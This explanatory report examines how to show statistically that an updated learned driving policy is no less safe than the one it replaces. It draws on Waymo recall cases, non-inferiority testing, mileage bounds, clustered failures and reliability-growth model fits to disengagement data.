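# Showing that an updated learned control policy is no less safe than the version it replaces

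## What does it mean to say that an update is no less safe?

A learned control policy is software, trained on data, that turns what a machine senses into what it does. Driverless cars and many newer robots run on such policies. Engineers choose a neural network, a mathematical function with a great many adjustable values called weights, and a training program tunes the weights until the outputs resemble good examples or earn a high score, so nobody writes out the behaviour rule by rule. Machines in service keep producing new data, so developers often retrain and replace their policies, and each replacement raises the question of whether the new policy is at least as safe as the old one. The current version is the policy now in service, and the candidate version is the update its developers propose to release.

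### What an update changes

Driverless cars usually run on more than one network. In a common design, perception software detects the objects around the car, prediction software estimates what they will do next, and a planner chooses the car's path. In *Continual Drive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) studied only the planning stage, using two planners with about two million and six million weights. Retraining can change every weight, or it can freeze the original network and train only small added modules called adapters, which held less than 2% of the weights in these two planners. Training only the adapters did not reliably affect driving less than retraining every weight.

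Developers may also add training data, replace the network's architecture, adjust a rule or threshold that surrounds the network, or redraw the map. A collision in Phoenix in May 2024 shows how closely these parts depend on each other. A car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, struck a wooden utility pole in an alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), filed with the US road-safety regulator, attributes the risk to a combination of four conditions: the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the driveable surface, the perception system had given the pole a low "damage score", the pole stood in the intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer clear. Waymo changed both the software and the map for 672 vehicles. In a safety claim, a "version" therefore has to mean the whole combination of network,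 surrounding rules and map that goes on the road.

An update can also cause a fault in a part of the system that it did not change. Waymo's cars already had features that stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025 the company issued a release that changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes moved off while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, because the new predictions led the software to classify the stopped car as an obstruction. Earlier releases did not behave this way, so this was a regression, meaning a situation that the current version handles and the candidate fails.

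### Failure rates and the conditions attached to them

A failure rate is the expected number of failures of a stated kind per mile, hour or task. In the school-bus case, the rate depends heavily on which kind of failure is counted. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week. That is some 14 million miles over the period, or a little under one citation per million miles. Neither the citation rate nor the collision count measures how often the cars wrongly passed school buses, because the first known event, on 22 September, led to no citation, and most of the miles were driven with no school bus in sight. The rate per encounter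 with a stopped bus would be far higher.

The acceptable failure rate depends on severity, the harm that a failure does or could do. Teaching slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce a scale by the software engineer John Musa. Under this scale, the acceptable rate is one failure per hour if each costs a dollar, one per million hours if a failure would kill one or two people, and one per billion hours if it would kill hundreds. A single count of failures of different severity is hard to interpret because a fall in scraped bumpers can offset a rise in injuries.

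Whether an update counts as no less safe also depends on what is included in the system. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the US transport accident investigator NTSB, gives a preliminary account of an event in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote human assistant a prompt asking whether the bus had active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. An assessor who counts only failures of the policy might leave this event out, but one who counts failures of the service has to include it. A comparison between two versions is worthless unless both counts follow the same convention.

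A rate also belongs to a place. The operational profile describes the situations that a system meets in use and how often it meets each; Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called it a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Briand (2010) drew the consequence for testing: a claim about reliability in the field needs test conditions that resemble the field. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, gave the relation in a compact form. Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the shares of tasks that fall into each type, and q₁, q₂ and so on the probability of failure on a task of each type. The overall probability of failure per task is then

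t₁q₁ + t₂q₂ + … + tₙqₙ.

The q values describe how the software performs in each type of situation, and the t values describe the world around it. A change in either can change the total. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered active construction zones, and the company halted freeway driving across the country (*Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, The Straits Times, 2026). Leaving the freeways removes some situations from the profile, whether or not anyone has repaired the software. Waymo maintained at the same time that its cars outperform comparable human benchmarks. That claim is consistent with the failures in construction zones, because an average over all roads carries little information about closed lanes.

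A claim that an update is no less safe should also include the period it covers. Waymo finished installing its school-bus remedy on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports both statements. The period without citations includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, so it provides less evidence than its length in months suggests.

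### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A developer who calls an update safe may mean that it meets an absolute target, such as fewer than one fatal event per hundred million miles. Salako and colleagues used that rate, which is roughly the American average for human drivers, in an illustration. The developer may instead mean that the update has a lower average failure rate than the current version, or that it is no worse than the current version in any scenario group, which is a class of situations defined before testing and scored separately.

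None of this follows from meeting the absolute target. If the current version fails a tenth as often as the target allows, a candidate can fail five times as often as the current version and still meet the target. A candidate may also improve on a poor predecessor in every group and still be too dangerous to use. Less obviously, comparing averages can give a different result from comparing group by group, as the following invented figures show.

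| Scenario group | Share of encounters | Current version, failures per 100,000 encounters | Candidate version, failures per 100,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 90% | 20 | 14 |
| Junctions | 9% | 60 | 50 |
| Stopped school buses | 1% | 50 | 200 |
| All encounters | 100% | 23.9 | 19.1 |

The candidate's overall failure rate is a fifth lower than the current version's, but the candidate fails four times as often at school buses. School buses are so rare in this profile that the extra failures barely change the average. Suppose the operator sends more cars to residential streets at school hours, so that school buses make up 10% of encounters and ordinary traffic 81%. The current version's overall rate becomes 26.6 and the candidate's 35.8. The candidate has the higher overall rate once school buses exceed about 4% of encounters, even though neither version has changed.

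A claim about every group is more robust because a candidate that is no worse in each group is also no worse under any mixture of them. The claim therefore still holds if the operational profile changes, as long as the situations inside each group stay the same. That condition is a real weakness, because the result for each group is itself an average. The result for "stopped school buses" might hide an improvement on wide roads and a deterioration on narrow ones. Tests on predefined groups also do not rule out a deterioration in a group that nobody thought to define.

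Public statements about safety often support a claim other than the one at issue. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer said that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do (quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). That figure compares the fleet with human drivers, for one kind of crash, across its operations. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show whether the August release was worse than the one before it, as it was around school buses.

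### Non-inferiority and its margin

No finite test can show that two failure rates are exactly equal, or rule out that one is slightly higher than the other. Statisticians therefore use a weaker claim called non-inferiority, which means that the candidate is worse than the current version by less than a margin fixed in advance. If the current version fails 50 times per 100,000 school-bus encounters and the margin is 10, the developer has to show that the candidate fails fewer than 60 times per 100,000. Inconclusive evidence does not establish non-inferiority.

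In many release decisions, the developer instead compares the two versions and ships the update if the comparison finds no statistically significant deterioration. Suppose the developer tests both versions in the table on 500 school-bus encounters each. The candidate's failure rate is four times the current version's, but the expected number of failures is only one for the candidate and 0.25 for the current version. In about 29% of such tests, neither version fails, and the developer would correctly report that the test found no difference.

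*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) compares the two rules on a candidate whose true score is 0.20 lower than the current version's. The margin is 0.05, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard error of 0.10. Both rules use the same data and 95% confidence level. A rule that blocks the release only when the test detects harm lets this candidate through with probability 0.56. A non-inferiority rule, which requires the whole plausible range of the difference to lie on the acceptable side of the margin, lets it through with probability 0.0008.

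Weakening the test by doubling the standard error in the same model raises the harmful candidate's chance of passing the harm-detection rule to about 0.81, and with almost no data the chance approaches 0.95. A developer who follows that rule can therefore make a harmful candidate more likely to pass by testing it less. Under the non-inferiority rule, a weak test mostly hurts the developer, because good candidates fail to qualify along with bad ones. This is a serious problem where failures are rare, and it explains much of the appeal of the harm-detection rule.

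The margin is a judgement about how much additional harm is tolerable in exchange for the update's benefits, so statistics cannot supply it. Whoever sets the margin has to do so before seeing the results, because they could otherwise choose one that the candidate happens to meet. One margin will rarely suit every scenario group. For example, a margin of 20 failures per 100,000 encounters would allow the failure rate for ordinary traffic in the table above to double. Declines can also accumulate across releases. If five successive releases are each worse than their predecessor by just under the margin, the fleet can end up almost five margins worse than where it began, unless the developer compares each release with the same older version.

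### Two meanings of confidence

In classical statistics, confidence describes how often a procedure errs over many repetitions. If a candidate is worse than the margin allows, a non-inferiority test at the 5% level will pass it in at most 5% of attempts. Zhang and colleagues stress that this guarantee covers the release procedure, and that it does not give the probability that a particular candidate is safe or limit the share of unsafe versions among those released. Suppose a developer submits 100 candidates over several years, 90 unacceptable and 10 good. The test may pass four or five of the unacceptable ones. If it has a 50% chance of passing each good one, it will pass about five of those, so nearly half of the released versions will be unacceptable even though the test stayed within its 5% error rate.

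Bayesian confidence is the probability that the claim itself is true. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updates it with the evidence to obtain a posterior distribution. Suppose the assessor considers only two possibilities, one failure in 10,000 encounters or one in 1,000, and thinks them equally likely. After 2,000 encounters without a failure, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 86%. An assessor who began at 90% would end at 98%, and one who began at 10% would reach only 40%. This method gives the probability a regulator or passenger would naturally want to know, but errors in the prior affect the result, and Salako and colleagues warn that a wrong prior can lead to dangerously optimistic assessments without the assessor knowing it. For an update, an especially important prior judgement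 is the no-worse-than belief, which is the probability, held before the candidate operates, that its failure rate does not exceed the current version's. Even when the update only repairs known faults, that probability is below 100%, because repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Salako and colleagues suggest limiting it by how often comparable repairs have made earlier systems less reliable.

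## How much driving would a new version need to prove itself from scratch?

An assessor who does not trust any earlier evidence can judge the candidate only by its own failures on the road. Serious failures are so rare that the early count will probably be zero. That is still some evidence of safety, because a version that failed often would probably have failed by then.

### What a clean record rules out

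Let r be the failure rate per mile, and suppose that every mile carries the same chance of failure, whatever happened on the miles before it. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. The assessor wants the highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3.0. After n miles without a failure, the assessor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below

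3/n.

A million miles without a failure supports a claim of fewer than three failures per million miles. Confidence in that claim is meant in the classical sense, which *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes as a measure of how severely the test challenges an unreliable system.

The best-known use of this bound is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report that calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. At the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, the formula gives 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Less severe events are more common, so they require fewer miles: 3.9 million without a reported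 injury and 1.6 million without a reported crash.

All three distances are minimums because they allow no failures. One death during the test raises the 3.0 in the formula to 4.7, and the distance to about 435 million miles. A car that is safer than human drivers can also fail the test by chance. A car with half the human fatality rate would complete 275 million miles without a death only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the human rate 74% of the time. A developer who requires zero deaths will therefore reject many cars that are safer than human drivers.

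Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive if it did have fatal crashes but was 20% safer than human drivers. Showing this with 95% confidence and 80% power (an 80% chance that the test succeeds if the improvement is real) takes about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same 100 cars. An improvement of 5% takes 215 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this calculation, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, uses the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection is correct for large improvements. For a car 90% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 70 million miles, which is impossible because even a fleet with no fatal crashes has to drive 275 million. The inaccuracy matters much less for the 20% improvement, because about 99 deaths would be expected during the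 test.

The bound also requires the failure rate to stay constant while the miles accumulate. Zhao and colleagues say this describes a "finalised" vehicle in an unchanging environment, and note that developers usually update their cars while road testing continues. If each candidate has to prove itself from scratch, every release resets n to zero. They offer one argument for carrying n over between releases. A simpler safety subsystem, perhaps with no learned parts, might catch most of the policy's mistakes and bring the car to a safe stop. The car's overall failure rate could then stay roughly constant while the policy changed. They call this only a first approximation, because a new policy makes different mistakes. A subsystem that caught 99% of the old policy's errors could miss many of the new ones.

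### The infeasibility arguments of 1993

Engineers had encountered this problem in aviation long before driverless cars. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an assessor could conclude about such software from testing alone. They used a Bayesian calculation for an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After T hours without a failure, the probability that the software will run for a further t hours without one is

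T/(T + t).

An assessor without strong prior beliefs can expect only an even chance that software will run without failure for as long again as it already has. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore requires a billion hours of testing without failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine. A 95% chance requires 19 times as much. Strong prior beliefs can reduce the testing needed, but then most of the confidence comes from those beliefs. For example, an assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand must be nearly that confident before testing starts.

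At NASA, Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a test would last. Software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding level, but warns that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

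Driverless cars are a less extreme case. At 25 miles per hour, the human fatality rate is about 2.7 deaths per ten million hours, some 270 times the airliner figure. That is just outside the range that Butler and Finelli called ultrareliable, which begins below one failure per ten million hours. More copies can also be tested at once. Butler and Finelli thought the cost of aircraft systems would rarely allow a test of more than ten copies, but an operator of driverless taxis has a whole fleet running the same software. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's fleet drove in 2025, the RAND minimum of 275 million miles would take a little over two and a half years. A large operator can therefore reach that minimum, but only if it leaves the software unchanged for that long.

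Littlewood and Strigini argued that an operator cannot exempt even small repairs from proving themselves from scratch on the strength of testing alone, because there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. To be highly confident that a program is as reliable after a repair as before, the assessor has to be highly confident that the repair introduced no new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain that confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. Other kinds of evidence can reduce the driving needed, but the assessor then has to justify relying on that evidence.

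### Comparing the candidate with the current version

RAND's calculation treats the human fatality rate as a known number. Kalra and Paddock acknowledged that this was generous, since the rate is an estimate and had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. A test that treated both rates as uncertain would need more failures and more miles. An update usually needs such a test, because the developer must estimate the current version's rate as well as the candidate's.

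Suppose that both versions drive the same number of miles on the same kinds of road, and that the current version has a failures and the candidate b. The estimated ratio of their failure rates is b/a. Its logarithm is easier to analyse than the ratio itself, because it has a more symmetrical distribution. When failures are independent, a count with an expected value of m also has a variance of m, and the logarithm of that count has a variance of about 1/m. If the two versions are equally safe, each has the same expected count m, and the two variances add up:

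variance of ln(b/a) ≈ 1/m + 1/m = 2/m.

The standard error is the square root of this, √(2/m). To establish non-inferiority, the developer has to show that the ratio is below a margin M, where M is 1.25 for an increase of 25% and 2 for a doubling. The candidate passes if its estimated log ratio plus 1.645 standard errors is below ln M, which limits the chance of passing a candidate at the margin to 5%. For an equally safe candidate to pass 80% of the time, the test needs room for a further 0.842 standard errors. The expected count therefore has to satisfy

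ln M = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(2/m), which gives m ≈ 12.4/(ln M)².

Ruling out a doubling takes about 26 failures for each version, ruling out a 25% increase takes about 250, and ruling out a 10% increase takes about 1,360. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when counts are small. With 26 expected failures per version, an exact test to rule out a doubling has roughly 76% power instead of 80%.

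The test needs fewer failures if the candidate is better than the current version. If the candidate's true failure rate is 20% lower, ruling out a 25% increase takes about 70 failures from the current version and 56 from the candidate. Kalra and Paddock likewise suggested that a non-inferiority test could need fewer miles when the car is expected to outperform its benchmark. But if a developer plans for an improvement that doesn't happen, the test will be too small to reliably pass a candidate that is only as safe as the current version. The test also needs fewer failures if the current version has driven so far that its rate is practically known. An equally safe candidate then needs about 124 failures to rule out a 25% increase and 13 to rule out a doubling, provided the old and new miles were driven in the same conditions.

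The number of miles needed depends on the kind of failure. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) reported that Waymo's cars had 0.41 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, over 7.14 million miles driven without a human driver up to October 2023. That rate comes from only about three crashes, so its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 1.2. The table below uses this rate for injury crashes and the human rates from the RAND study for reported crashes and deaths. The times assume that a fleet drives two million miles a week, split equally between the two versions.

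| Kind of failure | Assumed rate per million miles | Driving needed per version to rule out a 25% increase | Driving needed per version to rule out a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 1.9 | 132 million miles (2.5 years) | 14 million miles (14 weeks) |
| Crash with a reported injury | 0.41 | 610 million miles (12 years) | 63 million miles (63 weeks) |
| Death | 0.0109 | 23 billion miles (440 years) | 2.4 billion miles (46 years) |

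Few versions stay in service long enough for most of these tests. Waymo, for example, took just under 13 weeks to replace the release that caused its school-bus fault. In 13 weeks, each half of the fleet in the table would drive 13 million miles. That is almost enough to rule out a doubling of reported crashes, but each version would have only about five injury crashes, enough to rule out a fourfold or fivefold increase at best. Even for the whole fleet, a crash summary published by Waymo lists only 111 injury crashes across all crash types, along with 48 crashes in which an airbag deployed. One comparison at the 25% margin needs about 500 injury crashes, half of them under each version.

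A fleet ten times as large could rule out a doubling of injury crashes in about six weeks, and a 25% increase in about 61 weeks. Safer cars would need a longer test, since halving the crash rate doubles every distance in the table. Simulation can produce rare situations on demand, but the developer then has to show that the simulated failures correspond to real ones.

These counts apply separately to every scenario group in which the developer wants to claim non-inferiority. Suppose, as in the invented example earlier, that the current version fails 50 times per 100,000 encounters with stopped school buses. Ruling out a 25% increase would take about half a million such encounters for each version, ruling out a doubling would take about 52,000, and ruling out a fourfold increase would take about 13,000. A developer who counts these encounters separately therefore needs far fewer of them to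 rule out a severe regression in a narrow group than to rule out a slight one.

### When failures come in clusters

All these calculations treat the miles as independent trials, like coin tosses, but driving often breaks that assumption. A car that misreads one temporary lane closure may misread the next one on the same street, and other cars with the same software may make the same mistake there. Sudden bad weather can also cause several errors close together.

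Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied the effect of such dependence with a simple model. Let x be the probability of failure on any one test, and let λ be the probability that a failure is followed by another on the next test. If λ equals x, the tests are independent, and if λ is larger, failures cluster. The probability that n tests in a row all succeed is

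(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

When failures are rare and λ is below 1, this is close to e^(−(1 − λ)xn). The 95% bound then rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − λ)n). If λ is 0.9, failures arrive in groups of ten on average and the required distance grows tenfold, so RAND's 275 million miles would become 2.75 billion. A λ of 0.5 triples the variance of a failure count, so ruling out a 25% increase from one version to the next would take about 750 failures per version instead of 250.

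When λ is 1, every test has the same outcome as the one before it, so additional testing has no value. The probability of a clean record is 1 − x, however long the record is. Software that fails with probability one in 10,000 would have a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

An assessor rarely knows λ. Salako and Zhao therefore used conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable answer among all priors consistent with a few stated beliefs. They considered three assessors of a nuclear protection system who were between 60% and 83% confident, before any tests, that its failure probability was at most one in 10,000. All three gave a 5% probability to clustering and 5% to the opposite pattern, in which failures and successes tend to alternate. As the system passed more tests, their confidence at first rose much as it would have under independence, then peaked and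 fell towards zero.

This seemingly paradoxical decline occurs because a long clean record has competing explanations. With any fixed failure probability above zero, a clean record becomes less likely as the number of independent tests grows, but with λ equal to 1 it is equally likely at any length. In practice, λ equal to 1 might mean that all the tests were easy or that the monitoring system missed the failures. Unless the assessor can rule out these explanations, they eventually account for the record better than a small failure probability does.

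Even slight doubt that tests are independent can greatly weaken the evidence they provide. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), by the same two researchers, considers software that passes 100,000 tests and whose developers aimed for a failure probability of one in 100,000. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.000047. If the assessor gives a prior probability of 0.35% to clustering, the 99% bound rises to 0.1. The effect is much smaller for software that might have no faults, because the absence of faults would also explain its clean record. Salako and Zhao do not extend that possibility to driverless cars, because they expect the cars' learned software to be imperfect.

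When the method was also applied to a car with a target of one fatal event per 100 million miles, miles without a failure could eventually lower confidence in the target. A few isolated failures could raise it, provided that a long run without failures followed, because they ruled out perfect clustering. Each further failure added considerably to the driving required.

These are worst-case results, and a real fleet is very unlikely to behave as though λ were 1. But they show a weakness that more mileage cannot fix. For example, more driving during the school holidays would have added little evidence about Waymo's school-bus fault. An assessor learns more by spreading the test over different places and seasons, and by checking whether the monitoring system detects known failures. If the software changes during the test, the model no longer applies, because Salako and Zhao assume that x and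 λ stay constant and list software updates among the changes their model cannot represent.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a developer could use them to estimate a crash rate after less driving. One way to do this is with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large or small observations. The developer first chooses a measure of danger, such as the shortest time gap between the car and another road user, and a threshold below which an encounter counts as a near miss. Suppose the threshold is one second, and let y be the number of seconds by which the gap falls short of it. A gap of 0.7 seconds gives y = 0.3, and a collision gives y = 1.

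For a wide class of distributions, observations beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold follow approximately the same form, the generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that a near miss has a shortfall greater than y is

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes how quickly near misses become rarer as they get more severe, and the shape ξ describes whether that decline slows or speeds up further into the tail. When ξ is zero, the expression becomes e^(−y/σ). The developer estimates σ and ξ from the observed near misses, sets y to one second, and multiplies the result by the rate of near misses to estimate the crash rate.

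An invented example shows how much the crash estimate depends on the shape ξ. A car has 100 near misses in a million miles, and the scale σ is 0.2 seconds. The estimate is 0.67 crashes per million miles if ξ is zero, 1.7 if ξ is 0.1, and 0.10 if ξ is −0.1. At −0.2 the estimate is zero, because the fitted curve ends exactly at a shortfall of one second, the point of collision. A sample of 100 near misses determines ξ to within a standard error of about 0.1. Allowing for the uncertainty in both σ and ξ, one standard error on the crash rate is a factor of about 2.5 in either direction.

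Extrapolating from near misses can save less driving than their number suggests. After 25 million miles in this example, the developer would have 2,500 near misses and could use them to estimate the crash rate with a standard error of about 18%. Counting the roughly 17 crashes expected over the same distance would give a standard error of about 24%. Extrapolation therefore reduces the driving needed for a given precision by a factor of less than two. The factor rises to about 13 if the scale is 0.1 seconds and only one near miss in 22,000 becomes a crash, but the developer is then extrapolating much further beyond the data.

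The method also requires crashes to lie at the far end of the same distribution as near misses. Littlewood and Strigini gave a general reason to doubt this for software. A bridge under increasing load usually shows strain before it breaks, but software tends to fail on particular combinations of events, with no identifiable stress rising beforehand. The utility-pole collision in Phoenix fits this description. It resulted from a combination of map and perception faults, not a misjudged gap, so data on thousands of narrow gaps between cars would have provided little information about it.

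An update can change the relationship between near misses and crashes, even if that relationship held for the current version. A candidate that brakes faster might safely accept shorter gaps and so have more near misses but fewer crashes. Another might keep longer gaps from every vehicle it detects but fail to detect one kind of vehicle more often, which would reduce near misses while increasing crashes. Refitting the curve to the candidate's own near misses does not solve this, because the fit describes only the encounters that were close enough to record and the mechanisms that produced them. To verify that the curve still predicts crashes, the developer would have to count the candidate's crashes, which takes the mileage the method was meant to save.

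## Can a falling failure trend vouch for the next version?

Testing every candidate from scratch ignores the history of earlier versions. If failures have become rarer over twenty releases, a developer might reasonably expect them to be at least as rare after the twenty-first. Reliability-growth models quantify this expectation by projecting future failures from the trend of past failures as engineers fix faults. Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, proposed them for driverless cars because no developer is likely to keep its software unchanged for the 275 million miles in RAND's calculation.

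### From jet engines to software

In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, examined records for a jet engine, aircraft generators and other equipment that engineers were improving during testing. He plotted the average failure rate so far against the total hours of operation, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fell close to straight lines. Larry Crow, an analyst at the US Army agency AMSAA, later turned this pattern into a statistical model, now called the Crow-AMSAA model or the power law. For a fleet of cars, the expected number of failures in the first t miles is

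ct^β.

The failure rate at that point is the slope of the curve, cβt^(β−1), which is β times the average rate so far. The rate is falling if β is below 1 and rising if β is above 1.

Software does not wear out, so its failures come mainly from design faults, and a fault that engineers have properly fixed does not return. Zygmunt Jelinski and Paul Moranda built one of the earliest software models on this idea in 1972. Their program starts with N faults, each of which adds the same amount φ to the failure rate. Every failure leads immediately to a perfect repair of one fault, so after i repairs the failure rate is

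φ(N − i).

A program with 50 faults that each add two failures per million miles starts at 100 failures per million miles, falls to 60 after 20 repairs, and reaches zero after 50.

Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto replaced the fixed number of faults with an expected number a, and let b be the rate at which driving reveals each one. The expected number of failures in t miles is then a(1 − e^(−bt)), and the failure rate is

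abe^(−bt).

This curve also approaches zero, because in the model the number of faults is finite and repairs add no new ones. The Musa-Okumoto model, by contrast, has an unlimited number of faults. Each failure reduces the failure rate by a fixed proportion, so early repairs bring the largest improvements, and the expected number of failures keeps growing with the logarithm of the distance.

Repairs can also introduce faults. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) describes a class of "infinite" models, which assume for this reason that developers can never remove every fault. Bev Littlewood and John Verrall had allowed for harmful repairs in a different way in 1973. In their model, the failure rate after repair i is a random draw from a gamma distribution with shape α and an average of

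α/ψ(i),

where ψ(i) usually increases with each repair. The average therefore falls, but any single repair can raise the rate. If α is 1 and each repair halves the average, a repair still has a one-in-three chance of making the software worse. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) compared several models on data from past software projects and found the Littlewood-Verrall forecasts very accurate. Even this model assumes that the average follows a smooth trend, however, so it cannot identify which repair will be the harmful one.

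Retraining fits these assumptions poorly. The models describe a long series of small repairs to one program, but retraining can change every weight in a network at once. In the Jelinski-Moranda model, a retrained network would have a new N and a new φ, and we could not estimate either directly from the old network's failures. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) treat retraining as a kind of repair, but they also hold that evidence about reliability expires when the AI model changes.

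### What the model reports after a bad update

Suppose a fleet has had 100 failures in 10 million miles, over many releases, and the fitted exponent β is 0.6. The average failure rate is 10 per million miles, and the current rate is 6, with a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 7.9. If the trend continues, the rate will fall to about 4.5 by 20 million miles.

Suppose the next update triples the failure rate to 18. On release day the model still predicts 6, because it contains no information about the new version, and the true rate lies far outside its interval. The interval describes uncertainty about the past trend and assumes that the update continues that trend.

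Failures then occur about every 56,000 miles instead of every 167,000. But refitting the model corrects the estimate very slowly, because the curve has to stay smooth and the 100 old failures outweigh the new ones. After a million miles and 18 new failures, the refitted model gives a current rate of only 7.1 failures per million miles. Counting only the failures in the last million miles would give an estimate of 18, with a 95% interval from 11 to 28.

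For failures a thousand times rarer, the same update would raise the rate from 6 to 18 per billion miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would then take 28 weeks on average, or about 56 million miles, to have its first failure. Waymo took less than half that time to replace the release that caused its school-bus fault. The developer would also have had no trend to fit, because the original 10 million miles would contain only 0.06 to 0.1 such failures on average. A developer who wants to use a growth model for serious failures therefore has to fit it to a more common kind of event.

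### Fits to California's disengagement reports

The most common choice is the disengagement, when a human test driver takes over from the automated system, either unprompted or at the system's request. In 2014 California began a programme for testing automated cars on public roads with a driver on board, and required companies to report their disengagements every year. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) reports 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents over 1,116,605 miles between 2014 and 2017. That is about one disengagement every 210 miles and 127 disengagements for each accident.

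Merkel used monthly totals from Waymo, which had driven more than 1.4 million test miles in California, and from Cruise, a General Motors company that had driven about 141,000. He fitted the Musa-Okumoto curve and the S-shaped Gompertz curve to cumulative disengagements. For both companies, the standard error of the Musa-Okumoto curve was less than half that of the Gompertz curve.

Fitting past data is easier than forecasting, so Merkel also fitted the curves to the first two-thirds of the months and compared them with the rest. The Musa-Okumoto forecast was too low for Waymo and too high for Cruise, and the Gompertz calculation produced no plausible curve for either. Merkel considered the Musa-Okumoto forecasts broadly consistent with the data. But cumulative counts make any forecast look better than it is. Each month's total includes all the earlier months, so a large error in the latest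 failure rate can produce only a small gap between the forecast and observed curves.

An earlier paper by Zhao and colleagues, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), applied eight growth models to a longer Waymo record, with 528 disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, the models forecast how many miles the fleet would drive before the next one. The researchers had only monthly totals, so they placed each month's disengagements at random points along that month's mileage, and repeated the procedure to check how much the placement mattered.

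The test for bias used the probability that each forecast gave to a distance no longer than the one then observed. If a model is well calibrated, 10% of these probabilities are below 0.1, half are below 0.5, and so on, so a graph of the shares follows a diagonal line. Most of the models' graphs departed from this line. The Goel-Okumoto forecasts were more optimistic than the others, the Littlewood-Verrall forecasts were more pessimistic, and the Musa-Okumoto forecasts were the best calibrated.

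The researchers then used these past errors to correct later forecasts, a method called recalibration. For example, if a model gives a 10% probability to a short gap between disengagements, but gaps that short have occurred 25% of the time, the recalibrated forecast gives them 25%. Recalibration greatly reduced the bias of most models and brought their forecasts closer together, although it made the Musa-Okumoto forecasts slightly too pessimistic. The researchers then compared overall accuracy by checking which models had given the highest probability density to the distances that followed. After the 400th disengagement, four recalibrated models were about equally accurate, and all four did better than Goel-Okumoto. The best estimate was a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. If the distances follow an exponential distribution, that is about 90 disengagements per million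 miles.

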